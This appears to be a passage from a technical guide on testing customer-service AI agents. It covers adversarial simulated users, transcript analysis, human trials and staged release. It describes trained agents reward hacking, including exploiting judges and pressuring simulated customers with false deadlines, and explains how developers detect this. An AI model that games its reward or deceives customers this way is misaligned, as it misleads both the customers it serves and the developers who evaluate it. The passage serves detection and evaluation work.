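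StressSim tracks which parts of the goal are complete, plans the customer's next move and then writes the message. The search changes only the instructions for planning. It tries several versions on a task, keeps those that make the agent fail most often, and has a language model revise them after seeing what happened. Each task has a budget of 20 dialogues. The score for a dialogue is

−(share of subtasks completed) − 5 × (1 if the customer's behaviour was invalid, otherwise 0)

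A valid customer scores between −1, if the agent completes everything, and 0, if the agent completes nothing. An invalid customer scores −5 or lower, so the search can't improve the score by having the customer change the goal or withhold a necessary fact. Language-model judges decide whether the customer supplied all the required information and behaved naturally and consistently.

On *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, the search lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate from 58.8 to 38.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48.0 to 33.2 per cent. Sharma and colleagues emphasise larger relative falls, of 69 and 62 per cent, in the probability that four attempts at a task all succeed. That measure magnifies any change in the success rate. For example, if an agent's success rate on a task falls from 80 to 70 per cent, the probability of four successes falls from 41 to 24 per cent.

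Two people checked 100 of the conversations. They agreed fairly well with the automatic judge on overall validity, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 for one person and 0.84 for the other (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement was lower on whether the customer had given all the necessary information, at 0.34 and 0.74, mainly because the judge was stricter than the people.

The difficult customers were often specific to one agent. Customers found by testing GPT-5.4 nano also made Gemini 3.8 Flash less reliable, but those found with either model had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A search on an early checkpoint may therefore miss the weaknesses of a later one.

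Hand-written difficult users are worth trying before searching for difficult users. On MultiWOZ booking tasks, Gemini's probability of four successes fell from 0.92 to 0.16 with a hand-written user who asks for unavailable services, but only to 0.62 with StressSim. Sharma and colleagues say that this hand-written user strayed from its goal more often. That is true with the other two agents they tested, but with Gemini, 98 per cent of the hand-written user's conversations were valid at the first attempt.

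Any agent is likely to do worse with a user chosen to defeat it, so a drop in performance is not enough to show overfitting. Developers should run the same search on the untrained agent and see whether training made the drop larger. Sharma and colleagues did not make this comparison. Because the search looks for the worst case, it also does not show how many real customers would cause the same trouble.

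### Reading transcripts

Transcripts can help a developer find the behaviour causing a falling score. The developer can count short phrases in successful dialogues from the untrained agent and from a late checkpoint, then read the conversations containing phrases that have become much more common. In the example with three strategies, the false deadline rose from 2 to 54 per cent of dialogues, a change that would be easy to notice.

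Reading a random sample of transcripts also helps, because some tactics have no fixed wording. If a tactic appears in a share f of dialogues, the chance that n transcripts include it at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a tactic in 2 per cent of dialogues, that chance is 64 per cent with 50 transcripts and 95 per cent with 150. Readers can still overlook something the agent has stopped doing. For example, it may no longer confirm the date because the simulated customer always gets it right.

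Deleting a suspected phrase from saved dialogues and rerunning them tests its effect better than counting how often it appears, because a common tactic may have little effect on success. When Bao and colleagues warned their agents that a customer's reply might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after a reply with missing sentences, but success changed by only +1.9 points for the untrained agent and −1.2 points for the trained one.

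### Trials with people and staged release

Held-out simulators have sometimes ranked agents much as people did, but they have also exaggerated the differences between them, so a candidate for release still needs a trial with people. The experiment in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* is a practical model. Three separate groups of recruited customers attempted the same tasks, so the researchers could see how much the results varied between groups.

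Participants also rated the agent's efficiency and the number of questions it asked, and said whether they would use it again. They could report that the agent had correctly refused a request under the shop's or airline's rules. These answers add much to the benchmark's pass-or-fail reward, which was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversations.

Developers can test for a held-out decline by randomly assigning participants to the untrained agent, the chosen checkpoint or the final checkpoint, without telling them which. With 100 dialogues per agent and success rates between about 50 and 70 per cent, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. It may catch a serious failure, but the new agent could still be noticeably worse even if the trial finds no significant difference. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*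 estimates that its own design would need about 1,500 effective pairs to show that two conditions differ by less than 5 points.

Participants act out requests that are not their own, so the last test is a staged release to real customers. The new agent might handle a random 1 per cent of conversations at first, then 5, 25 and finally 100 per cent if the results remain good. Real customers have no hidden instruction that defines success, so developers have to rely on other measures, such as repeat contacts within a week, reversed refunds and requests for a human.

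Detecting rare problems takes more conversations in each stage. For example, detecting a rise in wrongful refunds from 0.5 to 1 per cent takes about 4,700 conversations with each agent. Developers should fix the size of each stage in advance, because checking every day and stopping at the first statistically significant improvement makes them more likely to mistake chance for a real improvement. They can still stop immediately if the agent does something harmful.

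Zhu and colleagues compared a live test of three chatbot models with simulated results and found that the two agreed in direction. No model that failed in simulation improved with real users, but three models are too few to justify skipping the live test.

### When to stop, release or go back

Developers should set the required success rate and the largest acceptable loss before seeing the results. Training can continue while scores with the held-out simulator used to select checkpoints are rising. It should stop if those scores level off over several checkpoints while training return still climbs. If the scores fall, developers should repeat the comparison on new tasks and with another held-out simulator, but not the one reserved for the final test. If the scores fall again, the best candidate is the checkpoint before the fall began. If they fall with only one simulator, the checkpoints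 from before and after the fall should both go into the human trial.

The chosen checkpoint is ready for staged release if it reaches the required success rate in the final simulated test and the human trial rules out an unacceptable drop in performance from the current system. Its transcripts should also contain no tactics that the developer would not want used on real customers, such as false deadlines.

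If the checkpoint fails, the tests that change one thing at a time can help the developer decide what to fix. An agent that does badly on new tasks with the simulator it trained with needs more varied training tasks, and an agent that has exploited the judge needs a better reward. The developer should change the simulator when the agent does well on new tasks and its scores remain high under a different judge, but its improvement over the untrained agent is much smaller with other users.

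Retraining should then start from a checkpoint at which the exploit was still rare. The most heavily trained agent in the three-strategy example used the competent strategy only 6 per cent of the time, so only 22 per cent of its groups of four attempts would include it. Even with a corrected simulator, training could seldom reinforce that strategy.
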